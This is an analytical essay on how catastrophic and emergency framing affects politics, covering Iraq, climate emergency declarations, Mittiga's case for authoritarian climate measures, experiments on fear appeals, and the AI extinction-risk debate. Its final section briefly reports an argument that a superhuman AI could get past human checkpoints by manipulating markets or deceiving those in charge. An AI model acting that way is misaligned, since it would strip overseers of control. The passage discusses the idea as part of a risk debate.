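In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to search for the weapons, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though it thought Saddam had hoped to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended. A British public inquiry under John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

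Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be false, just as buying insurance can be reasonable even if there is never a fire. The mistake in Iraq was to give the evidence so little weight. In early March 2003, the UN's nuclear inspectors reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. That should have lowered anyone's estimate of the danger and strengthened the case for waiting. Under the one percent doctrine, the report made no difference unless it pushed the estimate below 1%.

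### What securitization theory leaves vague

Iraq is a standard example of securitization, but it fits the original theory only loosely, partly because the audience is hard to identify. Paul Roe, whose work Balzacq and colleagues discuss, notes that Blair failed to win over the British public but won a vote in Parliament. Roe therefore distinguishes moral support from formal support, and Blair needed only formal support to go to war. The 1998 book did not explain how to tell whether an audience had accepted a claim. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies change gradually and for many reasons.

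The original theory also paid too little attention to context. Rice's warning came a year after the attacks of September 11, when Americans had good reason to take threats seriously. The same words might have had little effect in 1999. Most researchers now consider such circumstances, although they have been better at classifying them than at predicting which warnings will work.

Finally, the theory draws too sharp a line between normal and exceptional politics. Congress and Parliament both voted on Iraq, so the decision never left the ordinary institutions, though they examined it badly. A parliament may therefore keep all its formal powers and still give up most of its influence. Governments can also create harsh security measures without dramatic speech. Tugba Basaran found that states had used ordinary laws to set up airport zones for holding migrants.

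These weaknesses make the theory more useful for describing cases than for predicting them. Baele and Thomson add that researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches they study, and Balzacq and colleagues note that most studies examine successful attempts. We therefore can't tell from these studies how often claims of existential threat fail.

### Climate emergencies without emergency powers

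The response to climate change suggests that people can accept the language of emergency without accepting emergency measures. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in December 2016, apparently the first local government to do so. *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (Lazar and Wallace, 2025) reports that 2,364 governments at various levels had made such declarations by late 2024. Most declarations gave no one any new powers. *Public law paradoxes of climate emergency declarations* distinguishes them both from the states of emergency that governments declare during wildfires and from mere rhetoric.

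Researchers have found some effects on local policy. IGov, a research project at the University of Exeter, studied 237 British local authorities that had declared an emergency and found that they were setting earlier targets for cutting carbon, drawing up action plans and calling on the national government for help. In the Australian state of Victoria, 39 of 79 councils had declared an emergency by the end of 2022, and 34 of those then produced climate plans, according to Vote Earth Now's *Beyond the words*.

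It is harder to tell whether the declarations caused the plans. All but one of the 39 Victorian councils belonged to regional climate alliances, so many might have written plans anyway. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency* analysed the texts of 300 declarations and found that the most common motives were earlier environmental work, political positioning and pressure from civil society.

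A plan does not necessarily reduce emissions. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*, a campaign's own account of the Victorian study, lists whether emissions are falling as an open question. Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that a British charity found many councils had no milestones or clear path to their targets, and that their actions often did not match their rhetoric. In London, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) interviewed people involved in the declarations for *What next for local government climate emergency declarations*, and found that the declarations served partly as political gestures and partly as statements of intent or ways to prompt local action.

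Councils that declared an emergency mostly responded with targets and plans, which are ordinary politics. The evidence so far supports neither the hope that a declaration brings rapid action nor the fear that it suspends democracy.

### The trouble with deadlines

Campaigners have also tried to create urgency by setting deadlines. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up and asked what was supposed to happen next.

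A campaigner whose deadline has passed can say it is too late, which discourages further effort, or set a new deadline, which makes the next warning less believable. Neither response fits the science very well. Warming does more damage as it increases, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after the world has missed a target. Some parts of the climate system may have thresholds, but scientists cannot predict the exact year the world will cross them.

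In 2018, the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which many campaigners took to mean that the world had 12 years left. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued that the IPCC should publicly dispute this deadline because its own report had prompted it. One of them, the geographer Mike Hulme, later told Grist that the 1.5°C goal had been practically impossible from the start and had painted the world into a dangerous corner. Hulme also thinks people care about how climate change affects their lives, not about a global temperature.

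Hulme objects to emergency politics both because of missed dates and because a government that puts one number above everything else may neglect other things people need, such as cheap energy or land for growing food. It may then choose policies that cut carbon but make people's lives worse.

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw makes a left-wing criticism of apocalyptic talk about climate change. In *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), he argued that it presents carbon dioxide as an enemy threatening all of humanity equally, which hides conflicts between those who profit from pollution and those who suffer from it. In his account, experts then manage the problem within the existing economic system, and the public never gets to argue about the system itself. Swyngedouw's concern is this lack of debate, whereas Wæver worried about leaders who break the rules. In both cases, people lose the chance to choose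 between remedies.

Davidson and Kemp, in *Climate catastrophe* (2024), reject the view that discussing extreme outcomes must lead to bad politics. They distinguish *doomists*, who think catastrophe is imminent and unavoidable, from *risk realists*, who consider it one possible future that people can still prevent. This answers part of the objection to deadlines, because a risk realist can describe a terrible outcome without naming a date for it. It does not answer Swyngedouw, since people can agree on a risk and still disagree about who should pay to reduce it. (How frightening messages affect the people who hear them is a separate empirical question.)

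### Mittiga's argument for authoritarian measures

A few writers have asked whether climate change could justify real emergency powers. The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, gave the most developed argument that it could. It has five main steps:

1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. Mittiga calls this *foundational legitimacy*.
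2. Governments must also use their power in ways that citizens can accept. Today that usually means democracy and individual rights, but standards have varied between periods and cultures, so he calls this *contingent legitimacy*.
3. When the two conflict in an emergency, safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy democracy or rights for long in a society that has collapsed.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
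5. Democratic procedures and individual rights may prevent governments from acting fast enough.

Mittiga concludes that governments may relax or suspend democratic procedures and individual rights as far as a climate emergency requires. The measures he considers include restricting meat, censoring climate denial, barring candidates with a history of denial from public office, and creating institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He presents this as a warning that people who dislike the prospect of authoritarian government should act before it becomes the only option left.

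For the third step, Mittiga cites Abraham Lincoln's suspension of the right to challenge detention in court during the Civil War and the restrictions on movement during COVID-19. These examples show that democracies accept such trade-offs. But both emergencies ended within a few years, and Mittiga expects climate change to last much longer.

Mittiga's fourth step relies partly on the claim that the world must cut emissions by 80% by 2030 to have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2018 report gave a lower figure, a cut in carbon dioxide of about 45% from 2010 levels, which is still much faster than governments have managed. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, raises the question of what follows if the threats are dire but fall short of the political catastrophe he describes. Necessity would then no longer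 determine the answer, and people would have to argue about how to share the losses.

Mittiga illustrates the fifth step with Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax and the *gilets jaunes* protests against fuel taxes in France. These examples show that democracies sometimes refuse climate policies, but not that a government with more power could have imposed the same policies successfully, since people also resist authoritarian governments.

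### The test of necessity

Lazar and Wallace reply that emergency powers exist for situations in which a legislature cannot act in time. The danger must be urgent, sudden and temporary. They agree that climate change is urgent, but say there is time to make laws about it. The complaint against democracy is therefore that it is unwilling rather than unable to act, and using emergency powers to get around a public that has said no rejects democracy.

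They add that one country's emergency powers could not stop global warming unless other major emitters acted too. A government would also need good reason to think such powers would work better than ordinary ones. Nobody can guarantee that the right people would hold the powers, or keep them.

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga accepts that emergency powers must be necessary but denies that an emergency must be sudden and temporary. He imagines that scientists discover an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth at the end of the century, and that countries can avoid the worst only by starting work at once and continuing for decades. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency.

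Most people would agree, but the example doesn't settle the matter. Legislatures would have decades to fund the asteroid's deflection, just as they have had decades to vote on climate change. Governments would need special powers only for decisions that could not wait for a vote. Mittiga's case is strongest if a legislature refuses to act until the last moment, but even then its defenders would have to show that emergency powers could achieve what years of campaigning had not.

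The two sides also dispute the evidence. Lazar and Wallace say that democracies do more about climate change than authoritarian states, and that Mittiga himself cited research supporting this. Mittiga answers that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either, and that corruption or economic development seems to matter more. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) similarly argues that the type of regime is not the main constraint, because fossil fuel interests can capture both kinds. If the evidence is this thin, it weakens Mittiga's argument more, since he holds that emergency powers are justified only if they have a reasonable chance of success.

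The philosopher Stephen Gardiner warns in *Why Climate Action Demands Democracy* that unchecked power would bring its own risks of catastrophe. Manson's similar objection to the catastrophe principle relied on a far-fetched story, but this one has a historical example. Germany's leaders in the early 1930s used emergency decrees so often that rule by decree came to seem normal, and Hitler then used the same powers to suspend civil liberties in 1933.

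In a later article on Mittiga's book, Lazar argues that Mittiga's claims fail every step of a necessity test, and that apocalyptic framing can distract readers from facts and logic. This is harsh, because Mittiga's own limits require governments to show that a measure is needed, likely to work and no broader than necessary to meet the danger. But anyone who took those limits seriously would have to ask nearly all the questions that people often use the word "emergency" to cut short. Mittiga now puts his main hope in protest movements and in citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot.

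### When calling something a threat helps

Some emergencies do call for decisions outside ordinary politics. During an epidemic in which cases double every few days, a month of debate can lead to many deaths, and a health minister may need to close schools before parliament can meet. Several scholars think that Wæver and his colleagues exaggerated the harm done by securitization. One of them, Rita Floyd, proposed conditions under which securitization would be morally right: the threat must be real, the thing under threat must be worth protecting, and the response must suit the danger.

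A warning can also start a debate. In September 2014, Barack Obama called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a potential threat to global security and announced a military command centre in Liberia to support civilian relief. Before that, few American voters had reason to think about Liberian hospitals. Presenting a disease as a security threat can bring money and political attention to a problem governments have neglected.

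Calling a problem an existential threat can also change who deals with it. Stefan Elbe found that the securitization of HIV/AIDS favoured national responses over international cooperation. It also shifted work from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which could override the civil liberties of people with the virus. Politicians who present AI as a security issue may similarly draw attention to it but make decisions about it less open.

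Davidson and Kemp, who favour discussing the worst outcomes of climate change, acknowledge that talk of crisis can lead to undemocratic emergency measures, which they call the "stomp reflex". They think that people can guard against this reflex and that democracies need honest assessments of extreme risks in any case.

### Keeping emergency powers in check

Lazar and Wallace point out that emergency powers in a constitutional democracy change when deliberation happens but don't abolish it. The government acts first, then explains itself to legislators, judges and voters, who can approve or reverse what it did. Some of the deliberation can happen beforehand. After years of pressure from the Tsilhqot'in Nation over how officials had handled wildfires, British Columbia adopted a system in which First Nations, towns and the province agree on plans and divide emergency powers in advance. The system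 is largely untested, but it weakens the argument that there is never time to consult anyone.

Time limits are among the oldest safeguards. In the Roman Republic, as Mittiga notes, the Senate regularly reviewed and renewed a dictator's powers. But a limit does little if the person holding the powers can extend it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The Iraq authorisation had no expiry date, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited it to help justify killing an Iranian general. A limit is stronger if the powers end unless the legislature votes to keep them.

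Legislative review can fail. In July 1930, Germany's parliament used its right to revoke the president's emergency decrees, but President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the measures again. In 2019, the US Congress voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but President Donald Trump vetoed the resolution. Reviewers need the power to stop a measure, and the person under review should not be able to dismiss or overrule them.

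They also need to know the government's reasons, including the doubts of its own experts. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons and a shorter paper for the public. The secret version recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The public paper omitted this dissent. Members of Congress could read the secret version before they voted, but few of them did.

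## What catastrophic messages do to the people who hear them

A warning of catastrophe may lead voters and legislators to decide badly by changing how they think, even if they keep control of the decision. Suppose a scientist tells a town meeting that a proposed virus laboratory could start a pandemic. One resident now opposes the laboratory, and would oppose it just as strongly if the odds were one in a billion as if they were one in a hundred. Another is persuaded that the danger is greater than she had thought. Someone else can't bear the subject and goes home. A man who came to complain about the sewage works loses interest in his complaint. A woman shouts down anybody who asks what extra safeguards would cost.

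Critics of catastrophic rhetoric often treat these reactions as the same, but their consequences differ. Debates are meant to persuade people, and a resident who ignores probability may still argue at length about everything else. Only the woman near the front is trying to stop the discussion. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the other four reactions, mostly in separate experiments, and have paid much less attention to hers.

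### Ignoring probability

The best-known evidence that people ignore probability comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some students to imagine a chance of receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine the same chance of losing $20. The students said how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

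| What might happen | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Payments to avoid losing money roughly followed the expected loss, which rose from 20 cents to $19.80. Payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half, although the shock had become 99 times as likely. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that people judge emotional outcomes by how they feel about them, and that this feeling depends more on whether the outcome could happen than on how likely it is.

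The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency *probability neglect* and cited the shock experiment in a 2002 Yale Law Journal article. He argued that when a harm is vivid and frightening, people focus on how bad it would be and largely overlook how unlikely it is. They may then demand costly regulation of remote risks, and politicians may enact it. Sunstein also asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. A tenfold difference in the risk affected their answers less when the cancer was described in gruesome terms.

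Someone who accepts Pascal's arithmetic also disregards probability, but because of a calculation about an infinite loss. The students disregarded it for a shock they would have paid only $10 to avoid, even when it was almost certain. If Sunstein is right, a speaker can make the probability of a loss seem irrelevant without claiming that the loss is infinite.

Attempts to repeat the research have had mixed results. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2*, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, tested this on several thousand people in 2018. It found no such reversal, only a small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment.

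Other researchers have found a similar pattern with the side effects of medicines, but disagree about whether people ignore the probabilities or just give them too little weight. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov suggested that emotion may not be the main cause. People can multiply a sum of money by a probability more easily than they can a shock, because the money is already a number.

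People seem to respond weakly to probability, rather than ignore it, when a harm is hard to express in money, though the shock experiment involved neither a catastrophe nor a public decision. Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment came closer to both, and even people with protected values responded to probability in it.

### Being persuaded

In psychology, a *fear appeal* is a message meant to frighten people into following its advice by describing what will happen if they don't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. It measured persuasion as changes in what people thought of the advice, whether they intended to follow it and whether they did.

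Fear appeals worked on average, with a modest effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who received one ended up more favourable to its advice than about 61% of the people who had not. Messages were more persuasive if they described the harm as severe and also told listeners that they were personally at risk. They were also more persuasive if they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a habit such as exercise.

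Changing people's intentions is easier than changing their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw a flipchart without one.

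There is much less research on whether people can be persuaded that AI might cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

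Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a few people moving up one range can be enough to raise the median by 20 percentage points. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be compared, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

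Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Participants also became somewhat more confident in their answers.

The design allows only weak conclusions. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how answers would have changed after a different talk, or after an hour of conversation without one. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard someone argue for a high one. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and only half are in the before-and-after comparison. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared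 with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023 without that assumption, the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

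### Disengaging

Tannenbaum and colleagues looked only at studies that had compared several levels of fear, and did not find that very frightening messages persuaded people less than moderately frightening ones. Some psychologists have long suspected that very frightening messages work less well because they make people avoid the subject or dismiss the speaker.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the effect of *efficacy statements*, which assure listeners that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. According to several theories, fear without such a statement makes people feel helpless. In the strong version of this idea, the message backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had never heard it. In the weak version, the message is just less effective. They found support only for the weak version, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

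It is difficult to write an honest efficacy statement for a warning about extinction. A doctor can tell a smoker how much quitting will help, but a speaker who warns of nuclear war can't promise that signing a petition will make much difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that the speaker will be less persuasive than the doctor, but they don't suggest that the audience will be paralysed, which is what Martin feared.

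That conclusion is tentative. Much of the research concerned health, where the advice usually benefits the person who follows it. The research is also better evidence of how people respond to messages they have read than of whether they choose to read them, because participants in an experiment generally look at what the researchers give them, while at home they can skip it.

### Dire warnings about the climate

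The most cited evidence that catastrophic messages backfire is a pair of experiments that Feinberg and Willer reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They thought dire predictions about global warming might threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. If innocent people are going to suffer terribly, either the world is unjust or the prediction is wrong, and some people may find it easier to reject the prediction.

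The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study whose first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read an article about global warming. Every version began with the same facts, but some ended with devastation and others with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the devastating ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful ending reduced it.

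The second experiment tried to change how strongly people believed that the world is just. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people, recruited online, unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched a frightening video about warming. Those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were more sceptical about climate change than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

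Both experiments measured belief in warming, so they are evidence about persuasion. They bear on disengagement only if Feinberg and Willer are right that the sceptics were protecting themselves from an upsetting thought.

The samples were very small. An experiment with 45 people split into two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, nearly three times the average for fear appeals (0.29). Researchers would need nearly 190 people in each group to detect the average effect as reliably. Small experiments that do reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the effect.

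In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two co-authors called the pair's original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. They also noted that public opinion about climate change had shifted since 2011. They restated the original finding more narrowly than many people who cite it do. Dire messages had increased scepticism only among people with a strong belief in a just world, and only when the messages presented the problem as unsolvable.

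*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence, in five replication studies with 3,216 people, that three highly cited ways of presenting climate change were persuasive. The researchers then tested the ten most cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had a statistically significant effect. These results give reason to be cautious about any single well-known finding on climate messages, including one about messages backfiring.

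The effect of a catastrophic message seems to depend on which behavior researchers measure. In an experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and published in 2024, a gloomy message increased sharing of climate information on social media more than any of the ten other approaches tested. But it reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

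The evidence that apocalyptic warnings make people deny climate change is weak. Some listeners may react that way, particularly if they hear that nothing can be done, but campaigners have no good reason to expect most audiences to do so.

### Losing interest in other problems

Critics of warnings about extinction from AI often complain that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom.

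Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

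The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment had more participants and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Its margin of error includes a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so a small distracting effect is still possible.

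In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. This is a fair summary of the results, but the experiments measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

These studies also could not show what happens in a legislature or a foundation. Participants could rate every danger highly, because their rating of one didn't limit their ratings of the others. But if a committee with time for ten hearings holds six on extinction, it has only four left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about biased hiring software as before. A foundation with a fixed budget has the same problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Anthropomorphism in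 the age of Large Language Models* that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Warnings of extinction could also bring in new money and persuade the committee to hold fifteen hearings. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to examine records of hearings, grants and enforcement rather than survey more readers, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

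### Extinction and everyday harms

People can believe a warning without doing anything about it. Some campaigners therefore argue that those who want stricter rules for AI should talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations involved in campaigning or policy, so they have practical experience of the problem and some stake in the answer.

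Some researchers give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction might fail. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic to them. They also take more interest in information they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

To test their view, they showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

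Participants only stated preferences and did not have to act on them. Because they picked a winner and a loser each time, the results show only how the messages compare with one another. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, which suggests that the mention of catastrophe does not in itself put listeners off, though they may need to be able to picture it.

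The argument about death is the weakest of the three. In 89 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, the message explicitly mentioned death. They tested three predictions about when this should make a message more or less effective, and found support for none. All three came from the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on. The predictions were fairly specific, so the theory might still be right about extinction, but it has done poorly at predicting the effects of fear appeals.

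A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised trial that comes closer to measuring action. The research organisation Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

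The two tests had similar results for extinction but differed on which message to use instead. Jobs led in the American test and were well behind environmental harms in the British one, though the tests also used different questions and lists of harms. Findings also conflict on whether the public has become less worried. The post reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%.

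The post also compares a London protest over extinction, attended by about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in one Pennsylvania town, which got 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, and the residents had a particular planning decision to oppose. The second difference fits the research on efficacy statements, because the residents could see what their signatures might achieve.

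Some campaigners object that people who join a movement over jobs or water bills may never come to care about extinction. They might be satisfied by a retraining scheme or a quieter data centre, neither of which makes a dangerous AI system safer. A message that does badly with the public may also do well with legislators. The post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

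### Whether people stop discussing

None of these studies measured whether people refused to discuss a policy or tried to stop others from discussing it. The closest measure is still Tetlock and colleagues' question about wanting to end a conversation, but that question was about selling things like votes and organs.

The other effects could make a debate worse without ending it. If residents ignore probability, they may discuss the laboratory for hours without asking how likely an accident is. If many of them disengage, the meeting will continue with fewer and perhaps more extreme people. Residents who are persuaded of the danger may want to hear about every possible remedy, or may insist on the first one.

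Some indirect evidence suggests that frightening messages encourage people to talk. The vaccination review found that fear appeals generally led people to look for more information and discuss the subject with others. The gloomy climate message had a similar effect on social media. But these studies did not examine what people said, and someone can share a warning without considering what a remedy costs.

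Researchers could directly test the claim that catastrophic language closes down debate. They could give small groups a budget and a choice of policies for dealing with a danger, describing it to some groups as a serious accident and to others as the possible end of civilisation, with the same stated probability. They could then record how often people asked about costs, likelihood and alternatives, and how the rest of the group treated them. If the groups that heard about the end of civilisation asked fewer such questions, or punished the people who asked them, that would be good evidence for the claim. Until someone does this, the evidence comes mostly from historical cases such as Iraq and from experiments about sacred values.

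## The dispute over AI extinction risk

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Many people learned for the first time that AI researchers estimate the chance that their work will kill everyone. In the dispute that followed, both supporters and opponents of restrictions on AI claimed that the stakes were nearly unlimited.

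### What the estimates refer to

Axios collected several of the best-known figures:

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Catastrophe from AI, loosely defined |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

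The numbers are similar, but they measure different things. Amodei's could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Hinton's has no time limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, which would leave much more time to prepare.

Axios notes that researchers often use a figure like 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain. Other people hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

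In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). A person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of dying, so they may not think extinction is likely. Extinction also may not be what would move them to act, since it came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

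### Pascal's wager again

Critics have compared these warnings to Pascal's wager since at least 2023. That year, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, described the wager as "designed to end any reasoned debate" by treating an unlikely outcome as infinitely bad. The four researchers considered extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so people would have many chances to step in before AI could do without them.

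They also argued that anyone who accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research immediately, and that most AI researchers plainly don't. Researchers' reluctance to stop is weak evidence about what they believe. People often continue work they consider dangerous because they expect a rival to do it anyway, and Hubinger led a team at Anthropic while putting the risk of extinction above 10%.

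The point about checkpoints is better, and it is an ordinary argument about probability. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a system much cleverer than people could get past the later checkpoints by manipulating markets or deceiving the people in charge. The most reliable checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system. But people are unlikely to decide against building one unless they already take the danger seriously, which is what the campaigners are asking them to do.

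The writer Cory Doctorow repeated the charge in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), after a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI. Bengio had insisted several times that it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions when superhuman AI might do terrible things. Doctorow asked in response, "how do you know when you've lost?" He estimates that the world has spent $1.4 trillion trying to create superhuman AI, and argues that if another $3 trillion fails to produce it, believers can always ask for more.

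That is a fair question for investors, but it doesn't address Bengio's argument for precautions. Someone who warns that AI will escape human control can lose the bet in the normal way if AI systems become far more capable over many years and remain under control.

Doctorow also assumes that current AI isn't intelligent and that current methods won't make it so. If he is right, the danger Bengio describes is remote and the comparison with Pascal is apt. But Bengio disputes that assumption, and it has become harder to defend. Axios describes dramatic advances over the past year in AI's autonomy and in its ability to hack and to speed up AI research.

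### Why several percent is not Pascalian

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that 10% is an everyday probability. Its author puts the risk at about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison at any given time, and doesn't consider that Pascalian either. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* extends the point to risks of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. This seems right, since Rendall's homeowner had good reason to insure against a fire with a yearly chance of less than 1 in 2,000, and nobody would compare that to Pascal's mugging.

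A reader of the first post, who works in AI safety, suggested a stronger version of the charge. Even if the risk is large, one person may be able to change it only by a tiny amount. Suppose a law would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. But a campaigner who raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, so the case for campaigning begins to resemble a Pascalian argument.

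But the legislators who vote on the law are deciding about the whole 0.1 percentage points. The objection may matter to someone choosing a career, but it doesn't give a government a reason to ignore the risk, any more than the tiny influence of one vote makes an election unimportant.

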